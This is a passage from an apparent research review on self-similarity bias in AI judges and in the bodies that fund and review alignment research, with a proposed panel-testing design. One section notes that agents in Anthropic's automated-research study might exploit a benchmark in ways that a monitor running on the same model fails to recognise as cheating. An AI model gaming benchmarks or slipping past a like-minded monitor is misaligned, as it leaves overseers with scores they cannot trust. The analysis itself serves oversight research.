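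In one case the judge reversed the order of two models. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B.

These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. Goel and colleagues published a later version that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract reports the same conclusions but gives no figures. The judges all date from 2024. Accuracy influenced the scores of larger judges more than those of smaller ones, so current judges may be less affected by similarity.

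### Qualities that the accuracy score may miss

The judges marked written answers, but the researchers controlled for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Some models may be better at working out an answer than their multiple-choice results suggest. If models similar to the judge share this strength, they deserve their higher scores, and similarity will predict those scores even if the judge is unbiased.

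Even if the extra credit is undeserved, a correlation doesn't show whether it comes from shared errors or from taste. Goel and colleagues point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

A tester can still rule out hidden quality as an explanation by using only written answers known to be wrong. Suppose a judge approves 70% of the wrong answers that it would also have given, while a second judge, equally accurate overall but not prone to those mistakes, approves 40% of them. Both judges saw the same answers, so the 30-point difference can't come from how good or persuasive the answers are. It is good evidence that the first judge is missing errors it shares.

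### Judges and the models trained on their output

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to a causal test in *Preference Leakage* by creating the resemblance themselves. Developers often train a model, the student, on text written by a more capable model, the teacher. If the judge is the teacher or a related model, the student may have learned features that the judge favours for reasons unrelated to quality. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias "preference leakage".

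Researchers asked three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small student models on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged pairs of students on two sets of general questions. The students in each pair started as the same model and saw the same prompts, so they differed only in which teacher's answers they were trained on.

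The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% higher than the average of the two, which is 50%. If Gemini favours its own student by the same proportion, the score is also 20%.

For students built on Mistral 7B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. The score was lower when the judge and teacher were less closely related.

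| Relationship between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge, on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were an exception, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two kinds of student. Scores this close to zero could mean either that both judges were fair or that they shared a preference, because the score compares the two judges with each other.

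Preference leakage seems to arise partly because judges favour their students' style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small program trained for the task identified with 82% accuracy which of three students had written an answer. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions, which have definite answers, produced the least leakage.

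The main experiment has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show which judge was wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs of answers that included one from a model trained on GPT output. GPT-4's mistakes favoured these models over the ones they were compared with by 17.8 percentage points.

The same problem could affect an alignment proposal that trains a model on honest answers written by Claude and then uses Claude to grade the model's honesty. Some of the improvement in the model's grades might come from learning to write like Claude. Li and colleagues did not study alignment methods, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

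### Detecting dependence from shared failures

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so a tester usually has to infer a connection between two models from their behaviour. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers two tests for such a connection.

One test checks whether two models fail the same questions more often than the questions' difficulty would explain. It measures a question's difficulty by how many other models fail it, then estimates how often each of the two models fails questions of that difficulty. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they would both fail 2% of the time if their failures were independent. If they both fail 8% of the time, the excess is six percentage points. Easy questions count for more because capable models are less likely to fail them.

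The other test is whether two models, on questions they both get wrong, choose the same wrong option more often than the options' popularity would predict. Suppose that among other models that get a question wrong, 60% choose one wrong option and 20% choose each of two others. Two independent models would then choose the same wrong option 44% of the time (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). If a pair does so 70% of the time on questions like this, popularity can't explain all of their agreement. For both tests, the researchers simulate independent models repeatedly to see how often chance would produce an excess as large as the one observed.

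Kuai and colleagues applied the tests to 18 models from six families and found dependence both within families and between companies, including between recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. They then checked whether dependence predicts a judge's mistakes. For each model, they calculated what share of the answers a judge approved were correct, and how far this fell below the judge's usual share. On law and business questions, the shortfall was larger for models more dependent on the judge, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two tests. They had used biology and psychology questions to measure dependence, so the same questions could not have produced both results. On mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

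This evidence of bias is weaker than it looks, because the shortfall also depends on the accuracy of the model being judged. Suppose a judge treats all models alike, approving 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. About 97% of the answers it approves from a model with 90% accuracy will be correct, compared with 76% for a model with 50% accuracy. Weaker models also make more mistakes that could be shared, which can raise their measured dependence. The published correlations do not adjust for accuracy, unlike those of Goel and colleagues.

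The result for joint failures also depends on how much extra weight easy questions get. With no extra weight, the correlation between joint failures and the judge's shortfall on mathematics drops from 0.44 to 0.03. Kuai and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy when they used dependence to weight the judges' votes, compared with 88.1% from weighting by accuracy alone.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. CAPA also assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option, so it will rate two independent models as similar if both choose the same popular wrong answer. Tieman and Markou's own measure of shared failure excludes questions that both models get right and adjusts for popular wrong answers.

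They also tried to predict shared failures from ordinary writing, which would be useful for alignment proposals because these don't come with a list of options. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how many patterns two texts shared, they compressed the texts together and measured how much space this saved. Models that shared fewer patterns also made fewer of the same mistakes on ten separate benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. But the partial correlation was −0.22, which is too weak to certify that a particular judge is independent.

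All these methods compare models two at a time, so they can miss failures common to a whole group. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If they miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, every pair shares one mistake, but no mistake is common to all three. If they miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, every pair still shares one mistake, but all three fail question 1. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a preprint by a single author at a company, gives a real example. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

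### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA similarity to the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

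Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures.

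The strongest recent evidence that leading models make more similar mistakes than small ones comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). AI judges chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. On a dataset about the safety of AI answers, the correlations were 0.60 for the three leading judges and 0.29 for the small models. However, the errors of three Gemini models on the safety data were hardly more correlated than those of the small models.

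Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Wrong reference verdicts could produce much of this pattern, because good judges will all disagree with them. Suppose 5% of the reference verdicts are wrong and each judge independently makes a real mistake 4% of the time. The judges will appear 91% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.51. If they make real mistakes 35% of the time, the correlation will be only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues tested for this effect by flipping up to 10% of the reference verdicts at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this check for the small open-weight judges, where the effect should be slight anyway.

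Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the trend that Goel and Kim found. When a key is wrong, more accurate models would agree on the true answer and appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 MMLU-Pro questions on which all 37 models tested were marked wrong. Having experts recheck such questions would help distinguish errors the models share from errors in the key.

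Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the weaker models' deviations on 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.12 for the two best models, Claude and Gemini. This is the opposite of the expected trend, but it is based on only one pair of strong models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports more agreement between newer models but calls the trend only suggestive, partly because the newer models also differ in size. Agreement did not rise across several models that one company released over a few months.

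Models can also agree more because they make fewer mistakes. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used language models to measure features of company transcripts, and newer models agreed more on one measure because they calculated it more correctly. Studies that count all agreement, whether the answers are right or wrong, therefore can't establish that models increasingly share errors.

There is more evidence that current models share many errors than that this overlap is growing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would.

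Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. An unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others.

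## How funders, institutes, journals and laboratories choose alignment research

No published study appears to have tested for self-similarity bias in any body that selects alignment research. There are records of who holds the money, who works with whom and which criteria funders announce, as well as complaints from rejected applicants. Some of these records show concentration, with a few organisations making many of the decisions, and some show homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. To show biased judgement, researchers would also need to know which verdicts the proposals deserved.

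### The first round of the Alignment Project

The first round of UK AISI's fund drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund's £27 million covers the whole programme, including later rounds. About £15 million was available when the first round opened in July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), and most projects could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million. The fund also offered up to £5 million of computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

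Applicants first sent short expressions of interest. UK AISI assessed these against its five criteria, including relevance and feasibility, and compared each idea with its published research priorities. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with an institute staff member, called a Research Sponsor, on the project's plan, budget and explanation of how it would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals.

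About 700 applicants were rejected at the first stage and 41 at the second, so a study of the final panel alone would miss about 94% of the rejections. One institute controlled the first stage, so selection was heavily concentrated there. The institute's own outlook could also matter most at that stage, because its staff wrote the priorities in more detail for the areas they knew best. A proposal from an area they knew less well might score poorly for relevance even if the assessor applied the criteria correctly.

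The sponsors' help may have made the proposals better, but it may also have made them more like the institute's own work. A high final score in the second stage could reflect either change.

The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. A team from Yale and MIT is applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, and another at Stanford is trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. This variety suggests that the fund supports more than one discipline, but people from different disciplines can share an assumption, such as that a guarantee about a simplified model will hold for a real system. UK AISI's announcement doesn't break down the applicants by field, so outsiders can't compare success rates.

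The Alignment Project awarded a first-round grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the fund lists among the advisers who guide its direction and research focus. LawZero is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This resembles UK AISI's interest in debate, where one AI system tests another's claims. The award is therefore an example of homophily, both social and intellectual. It isn't evidence of bias, because the proposal may have been among the best, and the fund doesn't say that its advisers vote on grants. UK AISI also doesn't say in its announcement whether Bengio stayed out of the decision.

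It is also unclear whether any of the fund's industry partners helped to choose the 60 winners. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from its launch. UK AISI named OpenAI and Microsoft as new partners when it announced the winners, with OpenAI contributing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcement doesn't name the reviewers or board members, or say whether any funder had a vote. UK AISI told applicants that only certain funders would accept proposals from for-profit companies, and that the coalition might consider projects costing more than £1 million. Funders therefore had some influence over which projects were eligible.

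### How divided the research community is

Panels recruit from a research community, so divisions in that community can affect who judges whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented in 2026, Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They associate safety with the control of very capable systems and the risk of catastrophe, and ethics with present harms such as discrimination.

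Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the results, which left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so a pure safety paper scored 1 and a pure ethics paper scored 0. They labelled each author based on the scores of all that author's papers. They then excluded people with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

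Of the links between authors, 83.1% joined two people on the same side, safety or ethics. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. If authors in two groups like these had paired up at random, about 51% of links would have joined authors in the same group.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. The three percentages are consistent with each other if every author in the calculation belonged to one side or the other, but 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller may have left these authors out or assigned each one to the nearer side, and either choice would tend to make the divide look larger.

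Part of the 83.1% also comes from the method. When two people write a safety paper together, it pushes both of them towards the safety label, so co-authorship itself makes them look more alike. The result remained statistically significant when compared with networks whose labels were shuffled at random. But shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison can't show how much of the figure comes from it.

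Other measures show a milder separation. 16.9% of safety researchers and ethics researchers could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, but this share was nearly as high, at 52.9%, with shuffled labels.

The study is evidence of homophily among authors, but it has no data on reviewers, scores or rejected papers, so it does not measure reviewer bias. People choose co-authors for many reasons, including shared skills and a shared employer, so the same network could appear even if every reviewer were fair. The study also provides little evidence about schools of thought within alignment, because it would count both a theorist who wants proofs and an experimenter who trusts benchmarks as safety researchers.

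### Where the money comes from

A dataset published in 2026 gives a rough picture of alignment funding. It records 323 events involving 129 actors and 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 grants worth $763.6 million. Three sources account for 63% of that money: Open Philanthropy ($176.8 million), UK AISI ($159 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($144 million). Open Philanthropy, a US funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

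These figures indicate that funding is concentrated, but they count different kinds of money. UK AISI's total includes a £100 million programme budget, much of which may never have gone to outside researchers. Open Philanthropy's total rises to $304.5 million if its published annual totals replace the individual grants. The number of recorded events is even weaker evidence of concentration, because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones.

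The dataset is also unreliable as evidence of funders' tastes. It lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, although a keyword search found 657 papers on the subject in 2025 alone. But it puts $83.6 million of grants in mixed or unclassified categories, and it counts a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, separately because investors expect a return. It also contains no rejected applications, so it can't show whether a funder favoured researchers who shared its assumptions.

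Since 2023, governments have supplied much more of the money, so the field depends less on a single donor, but its judges are more independent only if the new funders consult different people. Rob Reich, who had held a post at the US AI Safety Institute, said in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, that small safety organisations had clustered in the East Bay, near San Francisco. He said they had ties to Open Philanthropy, to the rationalist community around LessWrong, or to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Reich knows many of the people involved, and his observation concerns homophily more than bias.

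### The complaint against grantmakers

In 2025, the director of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published a long criticism of five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. All five had declined to support the group, which then stopped operating. The director therefore had first-hand experience of their funding process and an obvious reason to think it unfair.

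The critic examined the public biographies of the funders' staff, counting people with some political experience as fractions of an expert, and found the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political experts. Almost none of the staff had experience of grantmaking outside effective altruism. The critic also estimated that the funders supported about three research projects for every advocacy project, and concluded that they probably preferred research because it was familiar.

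The census suggests that the grantmakers have similar backgrounds, though the ratio depends on the critic's weights and on counting recent graduates as researchers. It doesn't show that their judgement is biased. If three research groups applied for every advocacy group and the proposals were equally good, a fair panel would also fund them at three to one. The critic allows that grantmakers may simply understand the benefits of research better than those of advocacy, in which case they would need wider expertise. The dispute is also about research and advocacy on AI policy, so it is only indirect evidence of how funders choose between technical approaches to alignment.

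The critic also complained that funders rarely use formal criteria. Rejection letters gave no scores, and only general reasons if any. But the funders do have some procedures.

| Funder | Procedure described in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Six published considerations, including track record and cost-effectiveness, which staff weigh "holistically" |
| Longview Philanthropy | Published questions, with numerical predictions for the grants it recommends |
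| Long-Term Future Fund | An investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add scores, and the average must pass a threshold |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous recommenders give feedback and answer one round of questions |

None of these procedures specifies how many points a particular strength should earn. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund could give a proposal the same +4 for being well designed or for resembling the manager's own work. The lack of a scoring guide leaves room for bias but does not show that any occurred. A detailed guide could also favour familiar work if the people who wrote it shared one outlook.

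The funders know that personal ties can influence them. In 2016, Open Philanthropy warned that its approach risked leaving decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described a practice in which grantmakers always withdraw from decisions about romantic partners, very probably from those about employers or housemates, and probably from those about close friends. They normally disclose other relationships and still take part, so a grantmaker could help decide on a grant to an occasional co-author.

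### What the grantmakers and their defenders reply

The critic reported replies from several grantmakers, mostly from private exchanges. One said that cost-effectiveness in this field is so hard to calculate that funders mostly have to rely on their best qualitative judgement. Another feared that applicants would exploit fixed targets. If a fund rewarded meetings with politicians, for example, advocacy groups could arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic answered that a fund could also score the quality of the meetings and let its staff overrule the total score if they explained why.

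A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no universal criteria. This could protect applicants from the assumptions of a single school if the managers differ on the questions that matter. The same manager doubted that any functional fund uses formal criteria, but a critic gave counterexamples, including US programmes for homeless people in which judges award a set number of points for each result. Open Philanthropy had hired a policy expert in April 2025 and Longview was advertising for one, but the critic thought these steps were too small.

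In an online debate about government funding, an alignment researcher argued for choosing judges who understand the problem. Politicians can't evaluate alignment research, the researcher said, so they would defer to recognised experts. In a large field, recognition depends on what the typical researcher finds convincing. If most researchers are doing useless work, they will adopt standards that reward it and then decide who gets the next grants. Cancer research can partly recover from this because clinical trials show which treatments fail. Alignment has no equivalent test, so its funders need to recognise useful work themselves.

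Another participant, drawing on conversations with funders, replied that existing grantmakers mostly rely on superficial signs of quality and seldom examine the technical details, so spreading the money more evenly might work about as well. They pointed to France, where the state pays for many secure academic posts and mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States. Someone else objected that mathematicians can check a proof, but an alignment paper may contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

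The critic and the defender of expert funders agree that alignment grants produce little clear evidence of success. Because funders therefore can't rely on experience to correct their mistakes, the critic concludes that they should write down their criteria, while the defender concludes that they need deeper understanding. But a funder who selects judges for their understanding has to decide who understands, and may choose people who see the problem as the funder does. Government funding doesn't show whether this happens, since UK AISI spends public money and also employs alignment researchers to help choose the projects.

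### The Alignment Journal's review plans

The Alignment Journal's organisers think existing venues serve alignment research badly. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, machine-learning conferences overvalue short-term capability gains, and online forums examine only the most popular work in depth. They describe their tentative remedy in *An Alignment Journal*.

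The journal intends to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and more for finishing early. One reviewer of each accepted paper would write a public "reviewer abstract" describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organisers recognise that payment creates a conflict of interest, because an editor might pay friends more.

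The journal's plan could reduce the influence of social ties in some ways and increase it in others. Reviewers will know who wrote a paper, as they did at *PLOS ONE*, where reviewers were kinder to their co-authors, but editors will typically invite no more than one reviewer whom the author suggested. The journal also plans to announce submissions publicly so that researchers can volunteer to review them. This may attract people with the right knowledge, but the people most interested in a paper may be those already inclined to support or oppose it. The organisers want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines too, who may question assumptions that alignment researchers take for granted.

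The plan could produce a public record of rejected work, which funders seldom provide. The journal intends to publish combined data on its decisions, and researchers whose papers are rejected may make the review discussion public. Those discussions wouldn't be a fair sample, though, because researchers who feel mistreated are the most likely to publish them.

An earlier trial at the ODYSSEY conference offered reviewers up to $500 per paper. The organisers had expected conflict over the reviewer abstracts and found very little, but they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers when they described the trial. They were also still looking for founding editors when they published the plan for the journal. The journal began inviting papers only in 2026, so its plans show how the organisers hope to choose research, but nobody can test its decisions for bias until it has a longer record.

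### How Anthropic scored its automated researchers

In the August 2026 study of Anthropic's automated researchers, described earlier, a program ranked the training methods by the geometric mean of their benchmark scores. A method that closed 40% of the gap to a perfect result on each of two benchmarks would score 0.40. One that closed 80% on the first and 5% on the second would score only 0.20, although its ordinary average, 0.425, would be slightly higher than the first method's. Ranking by this formula leaves little room for a judge's taste, except in the choice of benchmarks and in any answers that a language model grades.

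Judge and author were most alike before the ranking, because the agents that wrote the methods and the monitors that checked them ran on the same Claude model. If Claude did not recognise some way of exploiting a benchmark as cheating, an agent might use it and a monitor might approve it. The method would then receive an undeserved score, even though the program calculated that score correctly.

The relationship between author and monitor creates a risk of shared error, but it isn't evidence that the monitors were biased. The leading methods also did well on benchmarks the agents had never seen, so they are less likely to have succeeded only by exploiting the original ones. That check covered only the leading methods, so it can't show how often the monitors approved other methods that broke the rules.

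## Designing a test for a panel that judges alignment proposals

A funder can test a panel for self-similarity bias by having judges from two schools of thought score the same proposals. If proposals tend to score higher with judges from their own school, differences in quality can't be the reason, since both judges read the same text. No funder appears to have tried this on an alignment panel, so the following procedure is a proposed design:

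1. Choose a measure of similarity and write it down, with the planned analysis, before anyone scores a proposal.
2. Use the measure to assign judges and proposals to schools.
3. Give each proposal to one judge from its own school and one from the other, drawing both at random from the judges who have no conflict of interest.
4. Have every judge read about as many proposals from their own school as from the other.
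5. Collect the scores before the judges talk to each other, since discussion can spread one judge's view to the rest.
6. Estimate how much a match between judge and proposal raises the score, allowing for the proposal's quality and the judge's leniency.
7. Include some proposals for which the tester knows the right verdict, to find out which judges are correct.

### Choosing a measure of similarity

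Co-authorship and citation data are the easiest to collect because the records are public, but they are only indirect evidence of what a judge believes. A tester could instead measure how often a judge's past verdicts agreed with those of a school's members, but this requires many proposals that both have scored. It is also partly circular, because the tester would be using agreement to define the school and then finding that its members agree.

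Stated assumptions are probably the best main measure, because shared error depends on them. Some evidence suggests that they matter when people judge alignment proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

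A short questionnaire could record such expectations in advance by asking judges how strongly they agree, for example, that honesty tests on today's models are good evidence about far more capable ones, or that a guarantee proved for a simplified model usually holds for real systems. Applicants might adjust their answers to please the funder, so two readers who never see the scores should classify the proposals instead. The tester must also decide beforehand what to do with proposals that fit neither school.

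Co-authorship is still useful as a second measure. If scores rise when the judge and author have published together but not when they only share assumptions, personal ties are the more likely cause.

### Estimating the effect of a match

The analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = proposal's quality + judge's leniency + δ × match + error

Match is 1 if the judge and the proposal belong to the same school and 0 otherwise, so δ (delta) is the number of points a match adds. The invented averages below show how the design separates δ from the other terms.

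| Proposals | Theorists' average score | Experimenters' average score | Own school minus other school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 2.9 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| Experimental | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Theorists are more lenient here, averaging 2.8 points across both rows compared with the experimenters' 2.6. Their leniency raises the difference in the top row by 0.2 and lowers the difference in the bottom row by 0.2, so averaging the two differences cancels it out and leaves an effect of 0.2 points. Someone who had studied only theoretical proposals would have put the effect at 0.4.

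Using another panel's scores to adjust for quality is riskier. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) examined an experiment at a 2017 computing conference in which only half of the reviewers could see the authors' names. The analysts had measured each paper's quality using scores from the reviewers who couldn't see the names. Because those scores were noisy, the adjustment could fail to remove part of a real difference in quality, which would then look like bias. Stelmakh and colleagues showed that a test designed to have a false alarm rate of at most 5% could have a rate of 50% or more.

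For example, theoretical proposals might really be 0.4 points better than experimental ones. If half of the variation in the other panel's scores within each school is noise, the adjustment removes only half of the difference. The remaining 0.2 points would look like favouritism towards theory.

### How many proposals the test needs

With one judge of each kind per proposal, the number of proposals needed is

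n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single score. The 2 appears because the difference between two scores contains two independent errors. 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

If σ is 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, the numerator is about 10.05. Detecting an effect of 0.2 points then takes about 250 proposals. Detecting an effect of 0.11 points, the bonus that Teplitskiy and colleagues found for each step of closeness at *PLOS ONE*, takes about 830. The 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's first shortlist would be enough to detect only effects of about 0.32 points or more.

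An error of 0.8 is plausible for alignment proposals. Scores in the study by Baig and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 0.94 on a 1–5 scale, equivalent to 0.70 on a 1–4 scale. That figure includes real differences between proposals, though these may have been small compared with the noise. When two researchers independently compared the same proposals, they agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

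Even 0.2 points could matter to an applicant. If a proposal has a 50% chance of passing when two judges from the other school average their scores, it would have about a 64% chance with two judges from its own school.

A funder with 101 shortlisted proposals a round would need nine rounds to reach 830 proposals. It could get almost as many in one round by having two judges score each of the 800 or so initial applications. This would take about 1,600 short reviews, but it would cover the stage where most applicants were rejected. Using two judges from each school per proposal would halve the number of proposals needed if judges from the same school make independent errors. If they share errors, the gain is smaller.

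The formula also assumes that the panel has many judges or that the funder cares only about the judges it tested. If ten judges read 250 proposals and favouritism varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the smallest average effect the test can reliably detect among similar judges rises from 0.20 to about 0.33. With 50 judges, it is about 0.23.

For panels that only vote to accept or reject, the tester can adapt a method from Stelmakh and colleagues that looks only at proposals on which the two judges disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 theoretical and 40 experimental proposals, and the theorist votes to accept 28 of the theoretical ones (70%) and 16 of the experimental ones (40%). The tester shuffles the labels "theoretical" and "experimental" at random many times and counts how often the gap is at least 30 points. Here that would happen in fewer than 2% of shuffles,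 so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Their method uses at most one vote per judge, because a judge's votes on different proposals are not independent. Few alignment panels have enough members for that. A tester who uses several votes per judge has to account for this dependence when calculating the uncertainty.

### Finding out who is right

Even a precise estimate of δ doesn't show which judges are right. In the invented averages above, theorists score theoretical proposals 0.2 points higher than experimental ones, while experimenters score them 0.2 points lower. If the two groups of proposals are equally good, both schools favour their own work. But if the theoretical proposals are 0.2 points better, the theorists are right and the experimenters' error accounts for the whole effect.

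Baig and colleagues used researchers' judgments as ground truth for testing AI models, because they saw no alternative on tasks this hard to verify. If all ten researchers shared a mistaken assumption, the test would count it as correct. To find such errors, a tester needs evidence that doesn't come from the panel or from people who think like its members.

### Planting flaws

One way to get ground truth is to plant a flaw. With the author's permission, the tester takes a sound proposal, makes a second version with one fatal flaw, and gives the two versions to different judges. Reviewers often miss such flaws. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, read three papers that each contained nine major errors. Each paper was read by between 418 and 522 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the errors.

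A test for self-similarity bias needs both ordinary flaws and assumption flaws. Ordinary flaws, such as a missing control group, break standards that both schools accept. Assumption flaws are easy to miss for someone who takes one school's assumption for granted. One aimed at experimenters might be an honesty test that the model recognised as a test, according to the proposal's own pilot results. One aimed at theorists might be a plan to use the debate protocol on plainly unstable arguments, to which the protocol's proof doesn't apply.

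Judges should write down their objections as well as their scores, because the objections help show why they might favour proposals from their own school. If they share the author's mistaken assumptions, they will miss more flaws in those assumptions than judges from the other school do, but no more ordinary flaws. If they favour the work out of taste, they will notice the flaws just as often but take off fewer points. If they know their own field better, they will catch more of its ordinary flaws.

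A judge who objects to everything will catch every flaw, so the tester also has to count false alarms on the sound versions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this for AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 recent preprints and also tested the reviewers on clean copies. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not measure false alarms. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, so some of their success may have come from objecting more often.

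A large blind spot takes few readings to detect. If judges catch 40% of the assumption flaws in their own school's proposals and judges from the other school catch 80%, about 20 readings by each group are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. If the catch rates are 50% and 60%, each group needs about 385 readings.

Good flaws are hard to write. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plant flaws in 1,858 experiment proposals reconstructed from machine-learning papers. The typical edit changed about 2% of a proposal of roughly 1,050 words. Automated checks removed pairs of original and altered proposals if a judge couldn't detect the flaw from the text provided or if odd wording gave away the altered version. Reviewers with graduate training then examined a sample, from which the team estimated that 86% of the flaws were real and consequential.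 In most of the cases they doubted or rejected, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but not that it had become clearly worse.

Two schools of alignment researchers might dispute even more of the flaws, so people from both schools who are not taking part in the test should agree that each flaw is fatal. They could also rate the judges' objections to conceptual proposals. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable scales. Its experts rated 951 critiques, some about AI safety, for qualities such as how central the disputed point was, how successfully the critique attacked that point and how correct the critique's claims were.

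Planted flaws can reveal only blind spots that somebody already suspects. If every school of alignment shares a false assumption, nobody will know to plant a flaw that depends on it.

### Hidden results and later outcomes

Finished research provides another kind of ground truth. The tester removes the results, gives judges the original plan, and asks how likely it was to succeed by a stated standard. If experimenters on the panel give their own school's methods a 70% chance on average and the other school's 50%, and 45% of each succeed, they overestimate their own school by 25 percentage points and the other by five. The 20-point difference is evidence of favouritism that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the proposals.

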